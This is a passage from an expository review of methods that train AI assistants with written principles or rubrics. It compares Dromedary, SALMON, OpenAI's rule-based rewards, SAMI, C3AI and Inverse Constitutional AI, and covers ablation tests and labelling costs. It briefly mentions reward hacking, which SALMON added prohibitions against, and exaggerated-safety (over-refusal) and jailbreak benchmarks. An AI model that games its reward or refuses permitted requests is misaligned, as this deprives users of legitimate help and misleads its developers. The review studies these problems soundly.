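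Individual rubrics also make a written standard harder to review and change as a whole. Mu and colleagues' 21 propositions fit on a page, and a policy team can debate each one. At seven to 20 criteria per request, 20,000 requests would have between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria. Each is readable, and changing one would change the reward for its request, but nobody is likely to read them all. To change the general standard, a developer has to edit the instructions for the model that writes the rubrics.

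The later *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses model-written rubrics that mark some requirements as hard rules, which is one way to stop several minor merits from outweighing a basic failure. In one published case, the user wanted an explicit statement on whether capturing carbon dioxide from the air is a significant financial venture. Other judges chose an answer that lacked this statement, partly because they wrongly believed that the competing answer omitted a date. The judge with the rubric applied the hard rule and chose correctly, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

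By 2026 researchers were also using rubrics for tasks with a known correct result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final result is right. It also describes a combination of rubric and verifiable rewards that did better than either alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites similar uses in models that work with images. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) have subject experts guide the rubrics for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Gaebler and colleagues' weighted criteria are closer to OpenAI's original purpose, because the same list applies to every request.

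## Testing whether the written rules made the difference

An assistant can improve after training with written rules even if the rules contributed nothing. The training also adds data, and a base model learns to answer questions from almost any large set of decent answers. The improvement could also come from the already trained assistant that wrote the answers in Hugging Face's recipe, Dromedary's example conversations, or SALMON's bonus for length. To show that the principles caused the improvement, researchers have to change the text of the principles and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

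### Four tests

To test whether the principles matter, researchers can delete them and run the rest of the procedure again. In critique and revision, for example, they would simply ask the model to improve its answer. If the resulting assistant is as good as the original, the gain came from something other than the principles. If it is worse, the principles contributed, though perhaps only by making the model more careful in general. Dromedary's example conversations also name the rules they apply, such as "7 (candor)", so a strict test would have to rewrite those conversations too.

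Replacing the principles with different or opposite ones gives stronger evidence, because the new text should change behaviour in a specific direction. If a developer replaces a rule for short answers with one for long answers and the answers get longer, the text controls their length. If nothing changes, the model is applying a standard from its earlier training. Few developers would want to train an assistant on reversed rules about harm, but they can easily check whether reversing the rules changes a judge's labels.

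Removing one principle at a time shows which principles matter. For Dromedary, this would take 16 more rounds of generating answers and fine-tuning. If an assistant trained without the candor rule invents more facts, the rule was helping to prevent that. If it behaves as before, either the rule had no effect or another rule covered the same behaviour, and researchers would have to remove the overlapping rules together to find out which.

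Researchers can check the finished model against each principle separately without retraining it. They give it requests to which the principle applies and count how often its answers comply. A low count shows that the principle failed, whatever the reason. A high count alone doesn't show that the principle made the difference, because the starting model may have complied just as often, so researchers have to run the same test on that model too.

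The table shows which of these tests each project ran on its principles. "No" means that its researchers published no such test.

| Test | Dromedary | Hugging Face recipe | SALMON | OpenAI's rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, principles deleted | No | No | No | Partly |
| Different or reversed principles | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| One principle removed at a time | No | No | Partly | No |
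| Trained model checked against each principle | No | No | No | Partly |

Sun and colleagues compared two versions of Dromedary, but both had learned from the same 16 principles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the principles' effect. Hugging Face's baseline was trained without any of the constitutional data, so it doesn't show what the same procedure would produce without principles. Its sarcastic variant had new example dialogues as well as new instructions, so the effect of the instructions can't be separated out. SALMON trained assistants on separate lists of principles, which tests the effect of replacing the whole list. It also added prohibitions to a list, but measured the effect only on the reward model.

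OpenAI compared assistants trained with and without rule-based rewards, but the one trained with them had also learned from ideal answers. OpenAI graded the finished assistants using the same propositions it had used in training, then combined the results into broad outcomes such as refusals and disallowed content. None of the four projects left one principle out of its list and trained an assistant on the rest.

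### Short and detailed judge prompts

Comparing Google's two summarisation prompts, one with detailed criteria and one without, amounts to a deletion test on the judge, PaLM 2 Large. Lee and colleagues measured how often the judge chose the answer that human annotators had preferred. They did the same for the two dialogue tasks, using 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, and tried each prompt with and without an instruction to reason in writing before choosing.

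| Judge prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The longer instructions raised agreement on summaries by 1.3 percentage points without reasoning and by 0.5 with it. They did not improve agreement on helpful dialogue, with or without reasoning. On harmless dialogue, they raised agreement slightly without reasoning and lowered it slightly with reasoning. With this many pairs, chance could shift each figure by about 1.5 points. Using the same pairs for both prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but several of these differences may still be noise.

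Worked examples sometimes mattered more than the criteria. Adding eight of them to the detailed summarisation prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

Lee and colleagues also trained two summarisation models, one on labels from the short prompt and one on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The judge's instructions can therefore affect the trained model, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written criteria because the detailed prompt also added reasoning. Reasoning alone had raised the judge's agreement on summaries by 1.4 points, about as much as the criteria alone.

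A reward model's agreement with human choices also didn't reliably predict the quality of the final summaries. The reward model trained on labels from the short prompt matched people's choices 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt. Yet people preferred the summaries produced using the second reward model.

The criteria probably made so little difference because the judge model had already learned what people like in a summary. Human annotators agree with one another on only 73% to 77% of such comparisons, which also limits how far better instructions can raise the score. That limit was probably higher in this test because Google kept only pairs on which the annotator had been confident. Removing criteria that match what the judge would choose anyway can't show whether it would follow a less familiar standard.

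### Training a model to depend on its constitution

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, trained a model to make its answers depend on the written principles. In their method, SAMI, a language model writes principles and their opposites, such as using emojis in a summary or using only text. A program combines these into contrasting constitutions, and the model being trained answers each request once under each constitution. Without anyone labeling which answers are better, training then makes each answer more likely under the constitution used to write it than under the others.

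If $y_j$ is the answer to request $x$ under constitution $c_j$, and there are $n$ constitutions, half of the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(y_j\mid x,c_k)}\right]$$

The other half compares different answers under the same constitution. With two constitutions, an answer that is equally likely under both has a term of log 1, or 0, because the constitution made no difference to it. If the answer is nine times as likely under its own constitution as under the other, the term is log(9/5), or 0.59. The maximum is log 2, or 0.69. The expression is a lower bound on the mutual information between answers and constitutions, which measures how much a reader could learn about the constitution from the answer alone.

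Mistral-7B's summaries scored only 0.10 on this measure before training, so they depended only weakly on the constitution. Fränken and colleagues then applied SAMI for a few update steps, no more than six for the final version. They tested the trained model on 250 requests about helpfulness and 250 about harmlessness, and GPT-4 judged which of two answers followed the constitution better. The trained model beat the original on 66% of the helpfulness requests and 77% of the harmlessness requests. It beat Mistral-7B-Instruct on 54% and 57%, respectively, though 54% of 250 requests is not clearly different from an even split.

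A further experiment tested whether the model had learned to follow principles in general. The researchers trained Llama-3-70B on 15 principles for summaries and held back five others. The trained model beat the original 60% of the time on the familiar principles and 63% on the new ones. When it reasoned first, the figures were 68% and 67%. It had therefore learned more than the 15 instructions. Which model wrote the principles seemed to matter less, since Mistral-7B and a larger base model, Mixtral, improved about as much with principles from Mistral-7B-Instruct as with those from the much stronger Claude Opus.

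Some of the gain may come from practice at answering requests, whatever the constitution. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) compares SAMI with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 judged SAMI better at following the principles in 58.15% of comparisons with fine-tuning and 57.5% with DPO, which suggests that the contrast between constitutions helps modestly. The researchers first tried to use the base model's own answers but switched to answers from the finished assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so distillation contributed to all three models.

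SAMI also differs from the 2023 projects because the constitution is still in the model's prompt when it answers users. The experiments show that training can make a model follow a text in its prompt, while Dromedary's developers wanted a model that would follow the text after it was removed. A side effect of keeping the constitution in the prompt is that the model may mention it to users. When asked for pranks with a pen, the trained Mistral-7B replied that "as per the constitution" it couldn't suggest illegal or unethical ones. It then offered five harmless ideas, of which the first and last were identical. This was more helpful than the original model's outright refusal, but the user wouldn't know which constitution it meant.

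### Checking a trained model principle by principle

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a model that had been trained on principles but did not have them in its prompt. They started from an assistant based on Llama-3-8B and trained it on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The preferred answer in each pair depended on a principle drawn at random from Anthropic's list of 58. They used ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no separate fine-tuning stage. They also trained a version with only 15 of the principles.

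The original and trained models then answered 300 new requests. For each of the 58 principles, a separate copy of Llama-3-8B chose the answer that fitted the principle better. If training had no effect, the trained model would win about half of these comparisons.

| Measure | Starting assistant | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate across principles | – | 45.5% | 45.9% |
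| Resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Handling of requests for misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

On average, the trained model followed its principles slightly less well than the assistant it started from, yet it did much better on all three safety benchmarks. Anyone who looked only at the benchmarks would probably have concluded that the constitution worked. Results also varied widely between principles. The model trained on all 58 principles won 62.7% of comparisons under a principle against aggression and 62.0% under one about caution with medical advice, but only 25.7% under one about friendly responses and 24.7% under one about putting humanity first. This pattern would fit a model that had become more guarded and less warm, although the researchers don't report a direct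 test of that.

The benchmark gains may not come from the text of the principles either. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train a version on the same conversations with the principles deleted, and extra training on harmful requests could have improved safety by itself. Their procedure also chose between existing answers without rewriting them, so if neither answer in a pair put humanity first, it could not select one that did.

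The version with 15 principles comes close to a removal test, since it leaves out 43 principles at once. The researchers chose the 15 with a statistical method that groups principles by which answers they tend to select, then drops the redundant ones. Results barely changed on most measures and improved on jailbreaks. The researchers see this as evidence that a short list can work as well as a long one. The results would be equally expected if the particular wording of the principles had little influence. Training a version on 15 randomly chosen principles would have helped to separate the two explanations.

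Before training anything, Kyrychenko and colleagues had also studied which wordings of a principle make a judge agree with people. They collected 185 principles, mostly from earlier AI research and psychology, and had Llama-3-8B apply each one to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen an answer. Agreement averaged 57.8%, not far above guessing. Positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable answer, had 27% higher odds of matching people's choice than negatively worded ones, which would raise agreement from 55% to about 61%. Principles about actions did slightly better than principles about character traits.

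On the helpfulness data, the best principle was to choose "the response that provides the better answer", which matched people's choices 68.5% of the time. This instruction leaves the judge to decide what makes an answer better, so the result supports the same conclusion as Google's short prompt, that a specific rule often adds little when the goal is to match ordinary human preferences.

The advice on wording did not hold for the trained model. Eight of the ten principles it followed best were worded negatively, and eight of the ten it followed worst were worded positively. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that clear prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract aims such as benefiting humanity. But a principle's subject may matter more than its wording, since the lowest win rate, 23.3%, was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. The results also call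 for caution because the model used to judge whether principles were followed agreed with people only 57.8% of the time.

### Recovering principles from preference data

People who choose between answers without a rulebook still apply standards, so ordinary feedback also contains unstated principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for recovering them. Given a set of labelled pairs, it looks for a short list of principles that a judge can use to reproduce the labels.

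A language model first reads each pair with its label and proposes rules that could explain the choice. The program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining rule to all the pairs. The program discards any rule that is relevant to fewer than a tenth of the pairs or gets more labels wrong than right. The rules with the best record become the constitution. A judge then receives the constitution and labels pairs that were not used to write it.

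Findeis and colleagues recovered a constitution from human choices in AlpacaEval, using 65 pairs to find the principles and 65 to test them. With the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the constitution as with it, because its judgments were already similar to theirs. They then reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels, and with one it agreed with 66%. On a larger set, with 324 pairs each for finding and testing, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

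This is a reversal test on the judge, and GPT-4o passed it. A written list can lead a capable judge to choose answers it would otherwise reject, which Google's comparison could not show. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists. A project that used a weak judge may therefore have had a well-written constitution but labels that mostly did not reflect it.

The method also supports the claim that feedback given without written rules still contains principles, including some that nobody would write down. Findeis and colleagues tested candidate rules on about 13,000 human choices. A rule to prefer the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57.1% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, a survey with participants from many countries. A rule to prefer numbered lists was right 62% to 73% of the time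 across three datasets, though it applied to fewer than half of the pairs. People in PRISM tended to choose the answer that put neutrality before information, while Chatbot Arena's users tended to reject it. A developer who trains on either dataset therefore adopts a position on neutrality without choosing one.

But a recovered list only describes the labels. Findeis and colleagues stress that a rule can predict people's choices without being the reason for them, and that quite different lists can explain the same data equally well. For example, when they ran the method six times on AlpacaEval's original labels, three of the lists favoured verbose or redundant answers, while one included a rule favouring concise ones. A person who chose a long answer may have wanted its extra facts, but the recovered rule would not show that.

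If a developer deletes the rule about length from a recovered list, the existing labels and any model trained on them stay the same. To change the model, the developer has to label new pairs with the edited list and train again, which Findeis and colleagues propose as a way to remove biases. Because the list then determines the training labels, it needs the same four tests as any other constitution.

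The claim about unstated principles is therefore right about where standards come from, but that doesn't make a recovered list of principles equivalent to a written list that determines the labels. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that even a list that determines the labels is not enough to determine the model's behaviour.

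## What written rules cost in labour, computing and upkeep

The 2023 projects that used written rules advertised how little human work they needed. Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary used "fewer than 300 lines" of human annotation and Dromedary-2 used six examples and 31 principles. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 answers. These counts leave out data that other people had already produced and work that doesn't look like annotation, such as writing a policy or correcting a prompt.

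### Fewer than 300 lines

Dromedary's 300 lines include 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five example conversations, for a total of 216 items. The Self-Instruct project had already written 175 of the prompts. Sun and colleagues wrote the other 41 items: the 20 types of adversarial question, the principles and the conversations. This count leaves out the prompt that made answers longer and the 910 short pairs from the Vicuna project that trained Dromedary to identify itself. Those pairs probably took little effort because they all served one purpose, but they outnumber the advertised lines three to one.

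Sun and colleagues compare their total with "at least 50K human/teacher annotations" for InstructGPT and Alpaca, a figure that combines human and machine work. Text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's 52,000 annotations, so producing them took computing rather than human labour. The Dromedary paper gives 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The SALMON paper, with the same first author, gives 12,725 example answers and 33,207 comparisons for InstructGPT, about 46,000 in all. The remaining 31,000 are probably requests that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, which need no label.

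A fairer comparison might be Dolly-V2, for which Databricks employees wrote 15,000 examples. Dromedary's 216 items are still far fewer, but one item can be a whole worked conversation with its reasoning, and writing that takes much longer than clicking on the better of two answers.

### Zero preference labels

The SALMON paper's table of human supervision lists six example answers and no preference labels for Dromedary-2, compared with 27,540 example answers and 1,418,091 preference labels for LLaMA-2-Chat. The researchers collected no new human preferences for Dromedary-2, but before introducing any principles, they trained its reward model on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic and 160,000 pairs from Stanford's SHP dataset. They describe the SHP pairs as synthetic, but SHP takes its preferences from Reddit users' votes, and Cui and colleagues list it among human-annotated datasets.

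These 320,000 pairs outnumber the 9,800 requests with principle-based labels by about 33 to one. Sun and colleagues included them to help the reward model generalise and to prevent reward hacking. Most of the model's ability to judge helpfulness may also have come from these pairs. Its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness test was almost the same before training on the principle-based labels as it was afterwards, when the model was given helpfulness principles. The paper doesn't report results for a reward model trained only on the principle-based labels, so it doesn't show how much the inherited pairs contributed.

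Sun and colleagues criticise earlier AI feedback methods because these "inherit the heavy dependency on the human-annotated preferences" of the assistants they start from. The criticism doesn't apply to their own assistant, which wasn't trained on such preferences, but it partly applies to their reward model.

The requests also came from existing sources, including the shared ChatGPT conversations from the site ShareGPT, Dolly, OpenAssistant and OpenOrca. Without the answers, these requests show what users want help with but don't teach a model how to behave. One of the six worked conversations also came from FastChat, the software project behind Vicuna.

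The figure of 31 principles is too low because it omits the three prohibitions against reward hacking, the negative versions of the ten labelling principles, and the five labelling principles that the reinforcement learning list doesn't repeat. Including these brings the total to 49, which is still only a few pages of text.

### 518 labelled answers

Of OpenAI's 518 answers, 268 were to requests that call for compliance, 132 to requests that call for a hard refusal and 118 to requests that call for a soft refusal. The researchers marked whether each of 21 propositions was true of an answer, so they may have made as many as 10,878 judgements. They then ran the grader on these answers, studied its mistakes and rewrote its prompts, often several times for one proposition.

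Mu and colleagues also assume that the developer already has a detailed policy, a moderation model that can find unsafe requests, and all the data needed to train a helpful assistant. The helpfulness data is by far the largest of these requirements. In their experiments, human safety data made up about 3% of the fine-tuning examples and 1% of the reward model's comparisons. The rules replaced only that share, and people still supplied the helpfulness comparisons.

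Mu and colleagues tested whether 518 human labels achieve more when they support written rules. They cut the human safety data to 518 answers and trained a medium-sized assistant on it. On their automatic test, this assistant had an F1 score of 81.5 for safety and willingness to help, compared with 94.1 for rule-based rewards and 85.7 for the full human data. Only 1.2% of its hard refusals had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% under the rules. The researchers call the comparison a ballpark estimate because different people labelled the two sets. It measures the saving in labels but not in total work, since the rule-based method also used a policy, tuned prompts and thousands of generated examples.

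The method also needs more computing than an ordinary reward model, which scores each answer once. OpenAI's grader judges 13 to 18 propositions per answer, each with its own prompt. Grading one answer to each of the 5,871 training requests takes about 84,000 judgements by a model roughly the size of GPT-4. Fitting the weights on four answers per request takes four times as many. Mu and colleagues later found that about 300 requests of each type would have been enough to fit the weights.

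### The four projects compared

For their main Constitutional AI model, Hugging Face's researchers used Anthropic's constitution and its 42,600 red-team requests, so they didn't have to write their own principles. Hugging Face tells readers that they "only need to define the principles", but its researchers also had to supply example dialogues and a large set of ordinary conversations. They then had to generate an answer, a critique and a revision for each request, or about 128,000 pieces of text in total. To do this, they built a tool that runs copies of a model across a computing cluster, divides the requests among them and shuts them down afterwards so that processors don't sit idle.

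The table lists these counts. Some of the figures for model calls are calculated from the numbers of requests, answers and principles in the papers.

| Project | Text written | New human labels | Human data and other material inherited | Model calls and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary | 16 principles, 5 conversations, 20 question types, a prompt for longer answers | None | 175 Self-Instruct tasks, 910 Vicuna pairs | About 725,000 answers; two fine-tuning runs of about 335 and 465 steps |
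| Dromedary-2 | 49 principles, counting negative versions; 1 new conversation borrowed, 5 adapted | None | 320,000 preference pairs, 150,000 requests, 7,500 mathematics problems | About 196,000 judgements for labelling; usually 100 to 200 reinforcement learning steps for the best results |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | 21 propositions with grader prompts, a content policy and a behaviour policy | 518 answers | Human helpfulness data, a moderation model | About 27,000 example answers; about 84,000 grader judgements per pass of reinforcement learning |
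| Hugging Face recipe | Example dialogues; 2 edited instructions for the sarcastic version | None | Anthropic's constitution and 42,600 requests; UltraChat and UltraFeedback | About 128,000 answers, critiques and revisions |

The computing figures aren't directly comparable, because a call to a model with 65 billion parameters takes much more computation than a call to one with seven billion. Longer prompts also add computation. For Dromedary's first round of answers, LLaMA had to process about 1,800 tokens of rules and examples with each request, or about 660 million tokens in total, unless the software stored and reused the unchanging part. Training Dromedary-2 with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the original model, saved enough memory to fit the four models that PPO requires onto a single processor.

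### Changing the policy

To correct a fault in human labels, such as the annotators' preference for a US suicide hotline, a developer first has to notice it and rewrite the instructions. OpenAI's researchers reviewed samples of the labels every week to look for such faults, and had to explain each new instruction to the annotators. The annotators then have to relabel the affected answers or compare new ones. Finally, the developer retrains the reward model and runs reinforcement learning again, and may only then discover another fault.

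Rule-based rewards make part of this much faster. OpenAI's list already has a proposition about whether an answer provides links or other resources. To change how that proposition counts in soft refusals, a developer updates the ranking of the example answers and refits about 20 weights. Mu and colleagues report that the fitting takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

OpenAI responded by preferring soft refusals that provide no resources at all, which also withholds the hotline number from users in the United States. A more precise rule would allow a hotline that works where the user lives. Adding it would require a new proposition, labelled answers to test it on, a tuned prompt, and a way to give the grader the user's country. A change takes the least work when the existing propositions can already express it.

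With SALMON, the developer could add the more precise rule to the reward model's prompt as a sentence, without new labels or fitting. Someone would still have to check that the reward model applies the rule correctly, and Sun and colleagues measured this for only one of their three prohibitions.

When the written rules change, critique and revision requires a new dataset and another round of training, as it did for Hugging Face's sarcastic version. Dromedary requires two new datasets and two rounds of training.

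All of these methods require retraining the assistant, so OpenAI's couple of minutes covers only adjusting the weights. Not having to wait for annotators saves more time.

OpenAI's experiment with outdated safety data is the best evidence that rules reduce upkeep. An assistant trained on the old data never refused in the ideal style when a hard refusal was called for. After the researchers added rule-based rewards, without relabelling the data or changing the fine-tuning examples, it did so in 75.2% of those cases.

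### What a label cost without a constitution

Projects that simply asked a model which answer was better had much lower costs. Dubois and colleagues paid $6 for 1,000 simulated comparisons and estimated that human comparisons cost about 50 times as much, or roughly $300. At these rates, labels for their 10,000 preference requests would cost $60 from models and $3,000 from people. Comparing one trained model with a baseline on their 805 test requests would cost about $5 with model labels and $242 with human labels.

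Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the human price on 304 words of reading at $0.11 per 50 words, and the AI price includes showing each pair in both orders. They left out the cost of training annotators, paying experts more and setting up the AI judge. Their AI labels cost ten times as much as those in AlpacaFarm, which saved money by putting several comparisons into one prompt.

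UltraFeedback took about 512,000 calls to GPT-4, half for the aspect scores and half for a separate critique of every answer. The dataset contains 340,025 preference pairs, and the same number of human comparisons would have cost between $102,000 and $228,000 at the two prices above. After Cui and colleagues released the data, others could use it without paying for labels, as Zephyr's developers did.

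According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the low price of AI feedback also opened these experiments to people who previously could not afford them. The book recommends trying AI feedback first, but says larger projects are likely to add human data eventually. As a rule of thumb, it describes human data as noisy but with little bias. If AI labels share a bias, collecting more of them doesn't correct it, so a low price per label can overstate the saving.

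Developers were still trying to reduce annotation costs in 2026. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a method that selects which pairs of answers to label and has a large language model label them. The model is meant to make annotation cheaper, not to replace human judgement fully. The method uses no constitution, but designing the judge still took work, as the researchers compared several judges, prompts and scoring methods before choosing a setup.

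### Why most projects left principles out

The reasons researchers gave mostly concern money and scale. Cui and colleagues name time, labour and the limits of human knowledge as obstacles to collecting feedback. They didn't simply follow Constitutional AI or Google's method because they thought both covered too narrow a range of tasks to improve a general assistant, and they wanted data with more varied requests and answers.

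Dubois and colleagues wanted to imitate human annotators, including their faults, and a list of principles would have worked against that aim. They found that a simulation with too few of those faults gave misleading results about training methods. They judged their simulation by whether methods ranked in the same order in it as with real people. Across the methods and models they compared, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

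A likely reason is that a capable judge made principles unnecessary. These researchers' results support this explanation, though none of them states it. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%). A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices on four datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 60.1% for the best open model with results on all four. From such figures, a developer could reasonably conclude that GPT-4 was already able to predict what people wanted.

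OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback and with written rules about refusals. Projects that used GPT-4 as a judge therefore relied indirectly on both human labels and written rules that they could not read or edit. An account of what UltraFeedback required should include GPT-4's training if the account for Dromedary-2 includes the preferences it inherited.

The benchmarks probably discouraged the use of principles as well. Dubois and colleagues assembled 805 requests, later used by AlpacaEval, from five collections of ordinary instructions. The 129 from Anthropic came from its helpfulness set, not its red-team set. Typical requests are about the causes of the Great Depression or how to improve one's handwriting. A principle about harmful requests could do little to raise a score on such a test, and a model that became more cautious might lose points. This is an inference, since the researchers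 present the tests as measures of instruction-following and don't discuss their effect on the use of principles.

Another possible reason is that a request for "the better answer" gives critics little to object to. Researchers who published lists had to qualify them, as Sun and colleagues and Mu and colleagues did. The other projects also took positions on what makes an answer good, but they had no list of specific sentences to defend. No author gives this reason, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for cost, since Cui and colleagues published the detailed scoring documents they gave to GPT-4.
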